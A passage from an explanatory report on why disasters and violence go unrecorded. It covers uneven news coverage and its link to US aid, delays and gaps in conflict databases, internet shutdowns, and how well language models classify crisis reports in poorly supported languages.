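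Coverage was very uneven. The median event had 13 English articles, while the most covered had 2,405. At least half of the events had no French articles. Among disasters, Cyclone Amphan in India had the most articles across the three languages, with 2,723. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines came second with 2,617, although the database lists one death. An earthquake in Turkey that killed 41 people had 1,100.

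### Deaths, national wealth and Africa

To explain these differences, Cai and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others constant. They calculated the average number of articles per event for each affected country and tested 47 possible explanations, including deaths, trade and shared languages. Their final model for disasters in US news accounted for about 60% of the variation between countries. Deaths were the strongest factor, but countries with a high gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, also got significantly more coverage.

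The researchers say that a disaster in Nigeria needed ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same attention in US news, and an attack needed 21 times as many. They don't show how they calculated these ratios, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Earlier research found a strong bias against Africa in US news. Cai and colleagues argue that GDP explains this better than geography does. In their model, being in Africa has no significant effect on a disaster's coverage once deaths and GDP are controlled for, and the estimate for Africa (0.34) is close to the one for Europe (0.47). If American editors neglected African disasters because of where they happened, those disasters should get less coverage than European ones with the same death toll in countries in the same GDP category.

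This is reasonable, but the data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. The model uses a yes-or-no measure of whether a country's total GDP, not its income per person, is high. The cut-off is apparently $500 billion, although the list of variables leaves out the unit. If so, India counts as high-GDP and New Zealand doesn't. Hardly any African economy was that large in 2020, so the model has almost no high-GDP African countries to compare with high-GDP countries elsewhere. With only 128 countries, a moderate bias against Africa could also go undetected. Even if GDP is the better explanation, people in most African countries still get less coverage.

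The study is also limited to three languages, so a flood in Sudan reported only in Arabic, or one in Mozambique reported only in Portuguese, would appear to have no coverage. The French results come only from outlets in France and Canada, so they don't show how the French-language press in West Africa covers disasters there.

The regressions cover only January to May 2020, when COVID-19 dominated the news, as the researchers acknowledge. The period ends before the worst of the South Asian monsoon and before the rains that flood Sudan in July and August. FAME's seven-day limit suits sudden events, and the study includes no droughts or famines, which have no obvious first day.

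### Floods draw less foreign coverage than earthquakes

Foreign news coverage of a disaster varies with its type. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 3,769 disasters and 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much more often foreign outlets mentioned a country in the three days after a disaster there. Mentions rose by 7.4% after earthquakes, 2.9% after technological accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. They found no reliable increase for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

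This suggests that the average flood hardly changes how much the rest of the world hears about a country. Foreign outlets may still have reported on some floods, because the measure counts any article that mentions the country, and a few flood reports could disappear among thousands about politics or sport. Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people. But floods like those in Sudan in 2018, which killed 23 people over about a month, may never produce a day that attracts much attention.

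How much coverage a country's disasters get depends on where the news outlet is. In Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh raises German coverage about as much as one that kills 43 in Italy. For Indian media, a storm that kills 45 people in Bangladesh is equivalent to one that kills 100 in Italy. A monitoring system that adds sources from many countries can therefore pick up disasters that matter little to editors in Europe or the United States, as long as its software can read those sources.

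Fetzer and Garg find that deaths increase coverage more when the reporting country and the affected country have strong social connections or genetically similar populations. Genetic similarity probably overlaps with distance, migration and shared history, so it may not be a cause itself. Trade mattered much less, which is consistent with regressions by Cai and colleagues across several reporting countries, where trade predicted coverage of terrorist attacks but not of disasters. The best model, which combined features of the disaster with links between the countries, explained only 19% of the variation in coverage, so death tolls and these links are not enough to predict which disasters will be left out.

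### Separating the effect of news from the effect of severity

Missing coverage matters more if it also reduces aid. This is hard to show because severe disasters attract both more reporters and more money, so coverage and aid would rise together even if officials never looked at the news.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) looked for something that changes news coverage but is unrelated to a disaster's severity. They begin with two storms in India. A storm in May 1999 killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta, and US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid. The US government gave no aid to the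 victims of the 1999 storm.

Two storms are too few to establish a pattern, so the economists studied 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. They checked whether each appeared on the evening news of ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN and whether it received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. About a tenth of the disasters made the news and about a fifth received relief.

Their first measure of competing news was the Olympic Games, which take up time in a news programme of fixed length but don't affect how deadly an earthquake is. Their second measure, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes that the networks gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. They controlled for country, type of disaster, year and month. They included month because both disasters and news vary with the seasons.

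A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up 2.4 extra minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. If competing news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, dividing one change by the other gives the effect of coverage:

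effect of coverage on relief = change in the chance of relief ÷ change in the chance of coverage

For each extra minute of news pressure, the chance of relief fell by 1.17 percentage points and the chance of coverage fell by 1.62. Dividing 1.17 by 1.62 gives about 0.72, which means that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 72 percentage points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives more than 100 points, an impossible result that shows how imprecise that estimate is. Eisensee and Strömberg used both measures together, accounted for deaths and the number of people affected, and estimated 68 points, with a margin of error from about 20 points to the maximum possible.

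This large effect applies only to disasters that would make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. A catastrophe such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would bring aid whatever else was in the news, and a tiny landslide probably never would. Averaged over all disasters, the economists think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. They estimate this upper limit by comparing covered and uncovered disasters with similar numbers of people killed and affected. Covered disasters were probably worse in ways the data don't capture, so the comparison is more likely to overstate the effect than understate it.

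A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

The main weakness is the assumption that competing news affects aid only through coverage. A political scandal or a terrorist attack might distract officials directly, whether or not it pushes a disaster off television. This objection applies less to the Olympics, and the result held when the economists left out the politically charged summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. It also held when they left out the periods with the heaviest news pressure, although the estimates became less precise. Newspapers probably had similar priorities to television, so the effect may come from news in general, not just television.

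### The Africa ratio and what later evidence adds

Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that an African disaster needed 40 times as many deaths as an Eastern European one of similar type and size to get the same expected coverage. In a separate table comparing continents with Europe as a whole, the ratio was 45 for Africa, 43 for Asia, 91 for the Pacific and only three for South and Central America.

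The figure of 40, which researchers often repeat, is very imprecise. The economists obtained such ratios by asking how many extra deaths would make up for a difference in coverage. Each extra death adds little to the chance of coverage, so a small change in that difference produces a huge change in the ratio. Given the margin of error in the table of continents, the ratio for Africa could be from about 11 to about 185. The ratios for types of disaster are even less certain. The economists estimated that a food shortage needed about 39,000 times as many deaths as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage, but the data include only 38 food shortages, of which about one made the news.

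The data are also old, and for most of the period they cover, the Cold War gave Americans a particular reason to follow events in Eastern Europe. The 2020 gap between Nigeria and Russia is smaller, at about ten times, but that doesn't show that the bias has shrunk, because the figure comes from different countries, online articles instead of television, and a different statistical model.

Some later evidence supports the original findings. Fetzer and Garg studied a different period and many more countries, and also found that earthquakes attract far more coverage than floods or droughts. But they measured coverage and not aid, as did Cai and colleagues, so neither study can confirm that news coverage brings aid.

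Cai and colleagues also tested the keyword method the economists used to find disaster stories. On English articles from 2020, it had an average precision of 84% and a recall of 78%, and it did far worse for some events. It may have worked better on the short television summaries the economists designed it for. If it missed some disasters that the networks covered, the Olympics pushed more disasters off the air than the economists measured, and the true effect of coverage on relief is smaller than 68 points. Such misses wouldn't affect the finding that fewer disasters received relief during the Olympics, because that comparison doesn't use the keyword search.

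Aid can fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to the news. The US office gave relief only if representatives of the affected population wanted it. *No relief* (Grossman, 2024) argues that some governments avoid seeking aid because it would make them look incompetent to powerful donors. Grossman expects this to be a particular problem in slow disasters such as droughts. Droughts also get little coverage, so someone who simply compares coverage with aid could blame journalists for a government's decision.

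The estimates also cover only whether one office decided to help, not how much it gave. That office belonged to USAID, the aid agency that the US government dismantled in 2025. The study is still good evidence that news can change official decisions about known disasters, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to today's aid budgets.

### Neglected crises in 2025 and 2026

Coverage has become more important to aid agencies as money has become scarcer. The UN estimates that 234 million people need emergency assistance, but its 2027 plan aims to reach only the 148 million in greatest need, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). That leaves out 86 million people even if donors fully fund the plan, which is unlikely. By November 2026, the UN refugee agency had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for the year, according to Al-Monitor's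 *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

Two aid organisations publish yearly lists of neglected crises. CARE ranks crises only by the number of online articles about them. For its 2025 list, CARE (2026) used a media-monitoring service to search five million articles from January to September 2025, in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish. It compared 43 crises that each affected at least a million people. The Central African Republic had the fewest articles, 1,532, although more than 2.4 million people there needed help. CARE says nearly half of the five million articles concerned Gaza, roughly 1,500 times as many as concerned the Central African Republic. Eight of the ten least-covered crises were in Africa. In each of the three previous years, all ten were in Africa, according to CARE's *10 crises to look out for in 2025* (2025).

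The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) ranks neglected displacement crises by media attention, funding, political will and the number of displaced people, all weighted equally. Its list for 2025, in *The world's most neglected displacement crises* (Abu-Hanna, Wanless and colleagues, 2026), begins with Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Colombia. Donors provided 38%, 27% and 29% of the money that aid agencies had requested for these three crises. The listed crises received 25% on average, down from 54% when NRC published its first list ten years earlier.

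That fall doesn't show that neglected crises lost out to famous ones. NRC uses low funding as a criterion, so the listed crises are underfunded partly because of how they were chosen. Overall funding for humanitarian appeals was also at its lowest level in a decade. NRC added the number of displaced people to its criteria this year, so the list is less directly comparable with earlier ones.

Sudan shows that news coverage isn't enough to secure an adequate response. The fall of the city of El Fasher in 2025 made international headlines, and people could see evidence of mass killings on social media and in satellite images. Abu-Hanna and colleagues say the extra attention brought neither adequate funding nor effective diplomacy. But they also describe the headlines as sporadic, and nobody knows how much help Sudan would have received without them. The case is still consistent with the finding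 that coverage can tip a close decision about a smaller disaster.

Only Honduras appears on both lists for 2025. Sudan tops NRC's list but is absent from CARE's, which isn't based on funding or political effort. CARE's choice of languages may also affect its ranking. Angola is seventh among its least-covered crises, but CARE didn't count articles in Portuguese, the country's official language.

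## Is violence recorded less where phones and reporters are scarce?

Almost everything in a conflict database starts with somebody's account of an attack, apart from what satellites can show, such as a burnt village. Attackers may threaten witnesses, close roads or cut the phone network to stop that account from spreading. Forecasters and aid agencies use these databases to judge where violence is rising, so they need to know whether a district with few recorded attacks is peaceful or just hard to reach by phone.

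### From an attack to a database entry

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project, records deadly organised violence. Like ACLED, it relies on human coders, who read news articles and reports from human rights organisations and enter the date, place and parties for each event. Accounts often disagree about how many people died, so the coders give both a best and a high estimate. For *The underreported death toll of wars* (2026), Vesco, Randahl and colleagues surveyed these coders about the deaths the records miss.

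ACLED draws mainly on local media. Its records for Africa from 2010 to 2022 contain 159,057 events, according to Renninger, Marin and colleagues (2026). They stress in *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* that these are reported events, not a full census.

POLECAT, the successor to a system called ICEWS, uses software instead, like GDELT. From a sentence such as "Gunmen killed six farmers near the river on Tuesday", a program extracts the attacker, the action, the victims, the place and the date. The program can process far more text than a team of coders, but it may count one attack several times if several articles report it. News organisations also often fail to report human rights violations, and the program can't find the ones they miss. *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data* (2018) examines this problem.

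Researchers still check machine-coded databases largely against human-coded ones, according to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026). So, as with the flood databases, an attack missing from both doesn't lower the measured recall.

### Do phones cause violence or reveal it?

A dispute over mobile phones in Africa shows how hard it is to tell missing records from real peace. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found that phone coverage substantially increases the chance of violent conflict. They divided the continent into grid cells about 55 km across and compared maps of phone coverage with the conflict events recorded by UCDP. The link held both across places and within the same places over time. They argued that phones help members of armed groups cooperate and coordinate attacks.

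Phones also help journalists. A reporter in the capital can call a witness in a village with a signal, and the witness can call the reporter. If this brings more attacks into the news, a comparison of recorded attacks mixes two ratios:

recorded attacks with coverage ÷ recorded attacks without = (true attacks with ÷ true attacks without) × (share recorded with ÷ share recorded without)

Suppose 100 attacks happen in an area with phone coverage and 100 in an area without it, and the database records 37 of the first 100 and 30 of the second. The area with coverage then has 23% more recorded attacks, so a researcher who assumes equal reporting will conclude that phones raise violence by 23%, although they have no effect in this example.

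To separate the two ratios, researchers need a list of attacks that doesn't depend on the news. For Afghanistan, Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used the military's "Significant Activities" reports, which he says contain almost all insurgent attacks, and checked which of these attacks had appeared in the international news. Dafoe and Lyall (2015), in *From cell phones to conflict?*, report that only about 30% of the fatal attacks begun by insurgents had appeared there. An attack was more likely to make the news if the area had phone coverage, if more people died, or if it happened near a town or city.

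Weidmann next applied Pierskalla and Hollenbach's method to Afghanistan, using each list in turn. Areas with phone coverage had more violence in the news reports, but coverage had no effect in the military records.

This is strong evidence that reporting can create a false link between phones and violence. It doesn't show what phones do in Africa, where their real effect may differ. Even in Afghanistan, the military records are probably most complete where there were troops to write them. In Iraq, Shapiro and Weidmann used similar military records and found fewer attacks in areas with phone coverage. As Dafoe and Lyall explain, a phone network can help fighters organise, but it also makes them easier to monitor through intercepted calls and informants. Which effect is larger could vary from one war to another.

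Attacks that reach the news may still be recorded in the wrong place. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Weidmann describes matching 1,077 deadly clashes from 2008 and 2009 in the news-based and military records. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the true one, and the errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. The news-based death tolls were better, matching the military ones in about half of the cases and not being systematically higher or lower. An aid team relying on a monitoring system built on such data may therefore go to the right district but the wrong village.

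### Testing whether the effect fades as attacks get deadlier

Researchers have usable military records for few wars, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only the news-based data. He assumes that an attack with 20 deaths will make the news with or without a phone signal, while coverage of an attack with one death may depend on somebody making a call. If phones only improve reporting, their apparent effect on violence should shrink as attacks become deadlier.

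The invented figures below show the logic. Phones have no effect on violence here, and 100 attacks of each size happen in each area.

| Deaths per attack | Recorded without coverage | Recorded with coverage | Apparent effect of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| 20 | 95 | 97 | +2% |

If phones really caused 50% more attacks of every size, the area with coverage would have 150 attacks in the bottom row, and the database would record about 146 of them. The apparent effect would then be about 53% instead of 2%.

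Weidmann sorted the attacks in the African data by deaths and estimated the phone effect repeatedly, starting with a group of the least deadly attacks and moving gradually towards the deadliest. The effect declined as the attacks became deadlier, as his explanation predicts. According to Dafoe and Lyall, it nearly disappeared for the deadliest attacks.

In North and West Africa, about 70% of recorded violent events but only 65% of recorded deaths occur within a kilometre of a road, according to figures that Renninger and colleagues cite. Recorded events farther from roads therefore kill about a quarter more people on average than those closer to roads. This may be because small attacks in remote places often go unrecorded, but attackers may also kill more people where help is farther away.

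The phone test is similarly ambiguous. Phones might help small groups carry out small ambushes but make little difference to an army that already has radios. The measured effect of phones would then be smaller for deadlier attacks, even if every attack were recorded. If phones instead helped groups organise their deadliest attacks, that real effect could hide a reporting artefact.

### The reply from 2017

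The supplementary appendix to *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* (Hollenbach and Pierskalla, 2017) showed that the test is also sensitive to how researchers rank the attacks, many of which tie. For 2008, UCDP's best estimate was zero deaths in 161 events and one death in another 164, and the data give no reason to rank one event in either group above another.

When Hollenbach and Pierskalla compared places within a single year and ranked attacks by UCDP's high estimate of deaths, the phone effect faded as attacks became deadlier, as Weidmann had found, but it didn't fade when they used the best estimate. They got the same two results when they broke ties at random 250 times. When they followed the same places from 2007 to 2009, the effect grew with deadliness or stayed level, whichever estimate they used. Because the result depends on these choices, the test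 is weak evidence on its own.

They also argued that phones should improve reporting least near a capital, where journalists already hear about most attacks. If the effect of phones on violence were a reporting artefact, it should therefore be weakest there, but they estimated that it was stronger near capitals. That estimate is so uncertain that it gives their argument little support, and they concede that the prediction would reverse if phones improve reporting more in cities. Dafoe and Lyall point to a study by Bailard that found a stronger link between phones and violence in rural regions, as expected if the link were a reporting artefact.

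Hollenbach and Pierskalla then asked how many attacks would have to be missing to overturn their result. They added fake attacks to cells that had neither phone coverage nor recorded violence, and estimated the phone effect again. They repeated this 1,000 times for each assumed level of missing attacks. The table shows how often the effect stayed above zero in the models that follow places over time.

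| Share of attacks recorded where there is no coverage | Fake attacks placed where violence was likely | Fake attacks placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | 93% | 79% |
| 75% | 86% | 66% |

The models that compare places in a single year were more robust. With fake attacks placed at random, the estimated effect was positive in every simulation, even with 25% of attacks missing. But a positive estimate can still be too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. It is also unclear where the fake attacks should go. Random placement puts some in places where violence is implausible, but the alternative uses recorded violence to predict where the missing attacks happened, so it may repeat the gaps in the records.

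The 25% means that areas without coverage have 25% fewer records than they would have with coverage, not that the database contains 75% of all attacks. Hollenbach and Pierskalla give the example of a database that records 50% of attacks in areas without coverage and 57% in areas with it. In the simulation, the areas without coverage count as 88% complete (50 ÷ 57), even though half of their attacks are missing. If the same seven-point gain started from 30%, they would count as 81% complete, and from 21%, as 75% complete.

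The simulation therefore covers some severe underreporting. The paper concludes that only reporting as poor as in Afghanistan would seriously threaten its finding, and then only in some of its models. Nobody has an African equivalent of the Afghan military records to check how good reporting was there.

Weidmann showed that phone coverage in Afghanistan affected which attacks were reported, enough to create an apparent effect on violence. Hollenbach and Pierskalla showed that a moderate reporting gap wouldn't easily erase the link they found between phones and violence in Africa. Whether phones cause violence in Africa remains open, but a monitoring agency can still act on the Afghan finding. If recorded violence rises in a district soon after a mobile operator puts up a tower there, the agency should check whether anything besides phone coverage has changed before it moves staff away from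 a district that still has no tower.

### Guatemala: silence as the killing peaked

Even very deadly attacks can go unreported. During Guatemala's civil war of 1960 to 1996, state forces moved in the early 1980s from selective killings to massacres in rural areas, and most of the dead were Maya villagers. *State Violence in Guatemala, 1960-1996* (Ball, Kobrak and Spirer, 1999) found that press coverage of political violence almost stopped at the same time. Violence peaked in this period, but a monitoring system that relied on Guatemalan newspapers would have shown it falling.

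Ball and his co-authors could see this because they had several kinds of sources. The CIIDH, a Guatemalan research centre, had gone through the newspapers for every day of the war and collected over 10,000 case reports. Another 4,000 came from documents, including the archives of human rights groups, and over 5,000 from testimonies. The press was the largest source by number of reports, but a single report might describe one murder or the destruction of a village.

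Davenport and Ball (2002), in *Views to a Kill*, compared newspapers, human rights documents and eyewitness interviews, and found that each recorded different kinds of repression. According to Razakason and colleagues' summary, newspapers concentrated on cities, where reporters could work more easily and where the papers' readers lived. Human rights groups emphasised events with many deaths and often reported them late. Eyewitnesses mostly described repression in rural areas.

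The eyewitness accounts also had gaps, because the interviewers could speak only to survivors they could find. They began in 1994 and 1995 with communities in hiding in northern Quiché and later worked in other regions. Two-thirds of the interviews were in Maya languages, so a Spanish-speaking team without interpreters would have missed much of this evidence.

The human rights groups couldn't fill the gap at the height of the killing in 1982, because no effective group was operating inside Guatemala. The testimonies that changed the historical record came more than ten years later, too late to warn anyone.

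A system that combines several sources is therefore safest when those sources fail for different reasons. Ten newspapers under the same censor add little protection. Local organisations can add more, but a government that arrests or murders their staff can silence them at the same time as the press.

### Why the most recent weeks look calm

Even recorded attacks may enter a database too late to affect a warning. Razakason and colleagues measured this delay by downloading ACLED's African data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025. ACLED overwrites an event's timestamp whenever it changes the entry, so they had to compare saved copies to find when each event first appeared.

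On 30 June, ACLED listed 445 events for the week beginning 17 June. By late December, it listed 870 for that week. More than half of all events in the study appeared within two weeks, but many took months.

Events with more deaths tended to appear sooner. Protests, whose organisers usually want publicity, were among the quickest to appear, while battles and violence against civilians were slow to appear once the researchers adjusted for differences between countries. Delays were longer in parts of Central and West Africa than in Southern Africa.

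Reporting speed also varied with politics. Razakason and colleagues estimated that events still missing from ACLED entered it at a weekly rate about 19% higher in democracies than in closed autocracies, and about 19% lower in electoral autocracies, which hold elections but restrict political freedom. Internet availability raised the rate by only about 5%. Government censorship was associated with slower reporting, but self-censorship by journalists was associated with faster reporting. The researchers suggest that where journalists censor themselves, some events may never be reported. Those events have no measured delay, so a country's reporting can look prompt because its journalists leave out the difficult cases.

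Distance from the capital had no consistent effect on how quickly events were reported. In Sudan it made almost no difference. In Cameroon, events near the capital and those very far from it were reported fastest, while those roughly 240 km away took longest. A correction that assumes remote places always report late would therefore be wrong in both countries.

These delays make the most recent weeks look calmer than they were. Suppose a region has 100 attacks a week for four weeks, and the database usually contains 50% of a week's attacks after one week, 62% after two, 70% after three and 75% after four. One week after the fourth week ends, the database would usually show 75, 70, 62 and 50 attacks for the four weeks, an apparent decline of a third.

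| Week | Age of data | Recorded so far | Usual share recorded by then | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 75 | 75% | 100 |
| 2 | 3 weeks | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| 3 | 2 weeks | 62 | 62% | 100 |
| 4 | 1 week | 50 | 50% | 100 |

If a forecasting model is run on the recorded numbers as though they were complete, violence will appear to fall by a third in three weeks, and the model may predict a further decline. Reports of deadly events arrive faster, so the average attack in the newest weeks will also tend to look deadlier than it is.

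Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating the present from incomplete data. Its simplest form is the calculation in the last column:

estimated total = events recorded so far ÷ usual share recorded by that age

Statisticians have used more elaborate versions since the 1980s, when they were tracking AIDS, and they used them widely during COVID-19. Razakason and colleagues propose nowcasting for conflict data but haven't yet built a model. They expect it to be difficult because reporting delays differ so much between countries. If only 20% of a country's attacks usually appear in the first week, 20 recorded attacks suggest a total of 100. Using a continental average of 50% would give an estimate of only 40, which would still make the country look calm.

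The simple formula also gives an estimate of zero for any district with no recorded attacks so far, however long the usual delay. More advanced models can use a district's history to estimate that some attacks are probably missing, but this doesn't work if none of the district's attacks have ever entered the database. Nowcasting only predicts records that will arrive late, so it misses attacks that will never be recorded.

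No nowcast could predict some late records. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from one organisation, Risk and Strategic Management, Corporation, all of them more than 40 weeks old. ACLED's count for the country in all of 2023 was 1,738. Razakason and colleagues removed this batch from their analysis because they were studying routine delays. The batch shows how much one additional local source can change an estimate of how violent South Sudan was.

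### When somebody cuts the network

Governments and armed groups can deliberately create a reporting gap by shutting down the internet. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the digital rights organisation Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Conflict was the leading trigger, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Myanmar had the most shutdowns for any reason, with 95, followed by India with 65. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) reports 30 shutdowns in 15 African countries.

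These numbers include blocks on single platforms such as Telegram, so many of the 313 shutdowns were not total blackouts. They are also minimum counts, because Access Now, which relies partly on news reports and personal accounts, may not hear of every shutdown.

In January 2026, Iran's authorities cut off communications in most of the country during mass protests, which made killings harder to confirm. By 12 February, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings and was still investigating more than 11,730 other cases. Millions of Iranians were still cut off in early March, during a US and Israeli military campaign against the country, so foreign monitors also had fewer witnesses to consult about the war.

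In Tanzania, people recorded the violence during a five-day blackout that began on 29 October 2025. Activists managed to publish some of the material in small batches, and the rest became evidence after the connection returned. Because the shutdown delayed these records, a nowcast based on ordinary weeks would have underestimated how many were still to come.

People in conflict zones have used satellite internet to get around such blackouts, and authorities have begun to target it. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024.

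A communications shutdown can warn people of an attack. In late January 2025, Myanmar's military cut internet and phone lines in Tamu township while carrying out air strikes on nearby towns. An aid worker said people there watched their phones and went into underground shelters as soon as the signal dropped, because they had learned that an air strike often followed.

Monitoring agencies could do something similar on a larger scale, since technical measurements can detect many outages without a witness. But the agencies would need to check the cause of each outage. Iraq, for example, repeatedly cuts the internet to stop students from cheating in exams. Of the 313 shutdowns in 2025, Access Now linked 70, or 22%, to killings, torture or other grave abuses in the same area and period. The true share may be higher, because Access Now needs evidence of abuse to make that link, and a shutdown makes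 it harder to collect.

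## What is lost when reports are in poorly supported languages?

A report of a crisis can get past an internet shutdown and still be missed because of the language it is in. Software works best in languages with plenty of digital text and human-labelled training examples. Researchers call languages with little of either "low-resource". Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that researchers working on language software ignore 88% of all languages. Many of these have few speakers, so the share of people affected is much smaller than 88%.

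### Four ways to lose a report

Some news is only ever spoken, for example on radio phone-ins, so a program that collects only web pages misses it. In August 2016, people on the radio in northern Uganda, where many programmes are in Acholi, were discussing cholera in refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak. A UN team found these discussions in its radio recordings (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017, *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda*).

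A monitoring system may miss a report because it doesn't collect reports in that language. CARE's count of neglected crises, for example, left out Portuguese-language articles about Angola.

Filters lose other reports. During the 2018 floods in Kerala, in southern India, some people tweeted in Malayalam using Latin letters. A filter that looks for "flood", or for Malayalam words in Malayalam script, would skip a tweet that mentions only "vellapokkam" (flood). To find such tweets, *Cross-Lingual Text Classification of Transliterated Hindi and Malayalam* (2021) had to search for a list of local words in Latin spelling. A language may also lack an exact word to search for. Luganda has no specific word for malaria, so the UN team in Uganda had to search for "omusujja", which means fever.

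Tools for locating place names have a similar problem. De Brito, Madureira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* that ready-made ones over-represent wealthier and English-speaking regions. These tools also handle rivers, roads and dams worse than cities, although people often use such landmarks to describe where a flood is.

The model may still misclassify a report that passes the filters. In one test, GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, chose the wrong type of event for 48% of Burmese news articles about conflict and protest. A better model would reduce these errors, but not the losses that occur before a report reaches it.

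### What the standard crisis datasets contain

Programs that sort crisis posts usually learn from tweets that people have labelled as related or unrelated to a disaster. For *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios*, Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues (2022) merged seven public datasets, which gave them 164,625 tweets about 53 events. English made up 83.7% of the tweets, followed by Spanish (7.3%), Italian (4.3%) and French (0.7%). Tagalog was the most common Asian language, with 502 tweets, and no African language was among the top ten.

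The countries in the dataset are more varied than the languages. For instance, Sánchez and colleagues tested their English classifiers partly on English tweets about floods in Pakistan and India. A dataset can therefore cover a country without including the languages that most of its flood victims speak.

Some datasets have labels that set aside text in languages other than English. *CrisisMMD* (2018) describes one early collection in which annotators had a single category for tweets that were "not in English or not understandable". Collections of longer documents are scarcely more varied in language. The humanitarian reports that experts labelled for *HumSet* (Fekih, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2022) are in English, French and Spanish.

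Developers still rely heavily on English data. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (October 2026) trained and tested its classifiers on 87,455 posts, all in English. *CrisiLangs* (October 2026) introduced 5,000 hand-translated examples in five languages for training models to write crisis warnings. It reports no known comparable training data in any language other than English.

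*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest dataset for conflict, with 39,786 articles in 20 languages, each paired with ACLED's record of the event. ACLED covers events reported in about 100 languages, but LEMONADE, which draws on 13 months of ACLED data, includes only languages with at least 500 events. It also excludes social media posts, which often depend on images, and the shortest documents, many of which came from local partner organisations. These choices are sensible for a test of reading news, but they leave out some of the sources most likely to carry reports in small languages.

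Semnani and colleagues trained the same model on different parts of LEMONADE to see what English-only training does. They measured its performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

| Training articles | F1 in English | F1 in all 20 languages |
|---|---|---|
| All languages, about 21,400 articles | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| English only, about 4,600 articles | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| All languages, a random tenth | 65.0 | 68.2 |

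A developer who tested only in English would see almost no difference between the first two models. The English-only model had about twice as many training examples as the model trained on a random tenth of the articles, but it did worse overall, so lacking other languages did more harm than having fewer examples. Some of the benefit of multilingual training, though, may come from learning what each language's news is usually about. For example, nearly all of the Korean articles describe peaceful protests.

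### How well models read conflict news

Semnani and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on LEMONADE. Each model read an article and chose one of 25 types of event, such as an armed clash, an air strike or a peaceful protest. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The last column shows the score for always guessing the most common type of event in each language.

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Always guessing the commonest type |
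|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72 | 65 | 55 | 31 |
| French | 73 | 64 | 52 | 30 |
| Arabic | 74 | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Burmese | 71 | 52 | 38 | 19 |
| Somali | 80 | 58 | 24 | 49 |
| Chinese | 85 | 46 | 67 | 89 |
| Korean | 86 | 72 | 51 | 99 |
| All 20 languages | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

GPT-4o scores 86% in Korean, but always guessing "peaceful protest" would score 99%. English, French, Arabic and Burmese are easier to compare because their articles describe a similarly wide mix of events. GPT-4o's scores in these four languages are within three points of each other. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scores 52–55% in three of them but only 38% in Burmese. In Somali, Llama scores about half what it would by always guessing the most common event type.

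The gap between languages depends heavily on which model an organisation uses. Small models are cheaper, and an aid agency can run them on its own computers where the internet is unreliable. But the places with unreliable internet may well be those whose languages small models handle worst.

Details were harder to extract than event types. GPT-4o's F1 for facts such as the place and the number of deaths was 85 in English and French, but 73 in Arabic, 72 in Somali and 71 in Burmese. Different events involve different details, which may explain part of this gap. Every system also struggled to identify armed groups and organisations that were missing from the training articles, with a best F1 of 30. A monitoring system could therefore report an attack correctly but fail to link it to earlier attacks by the same new militia.

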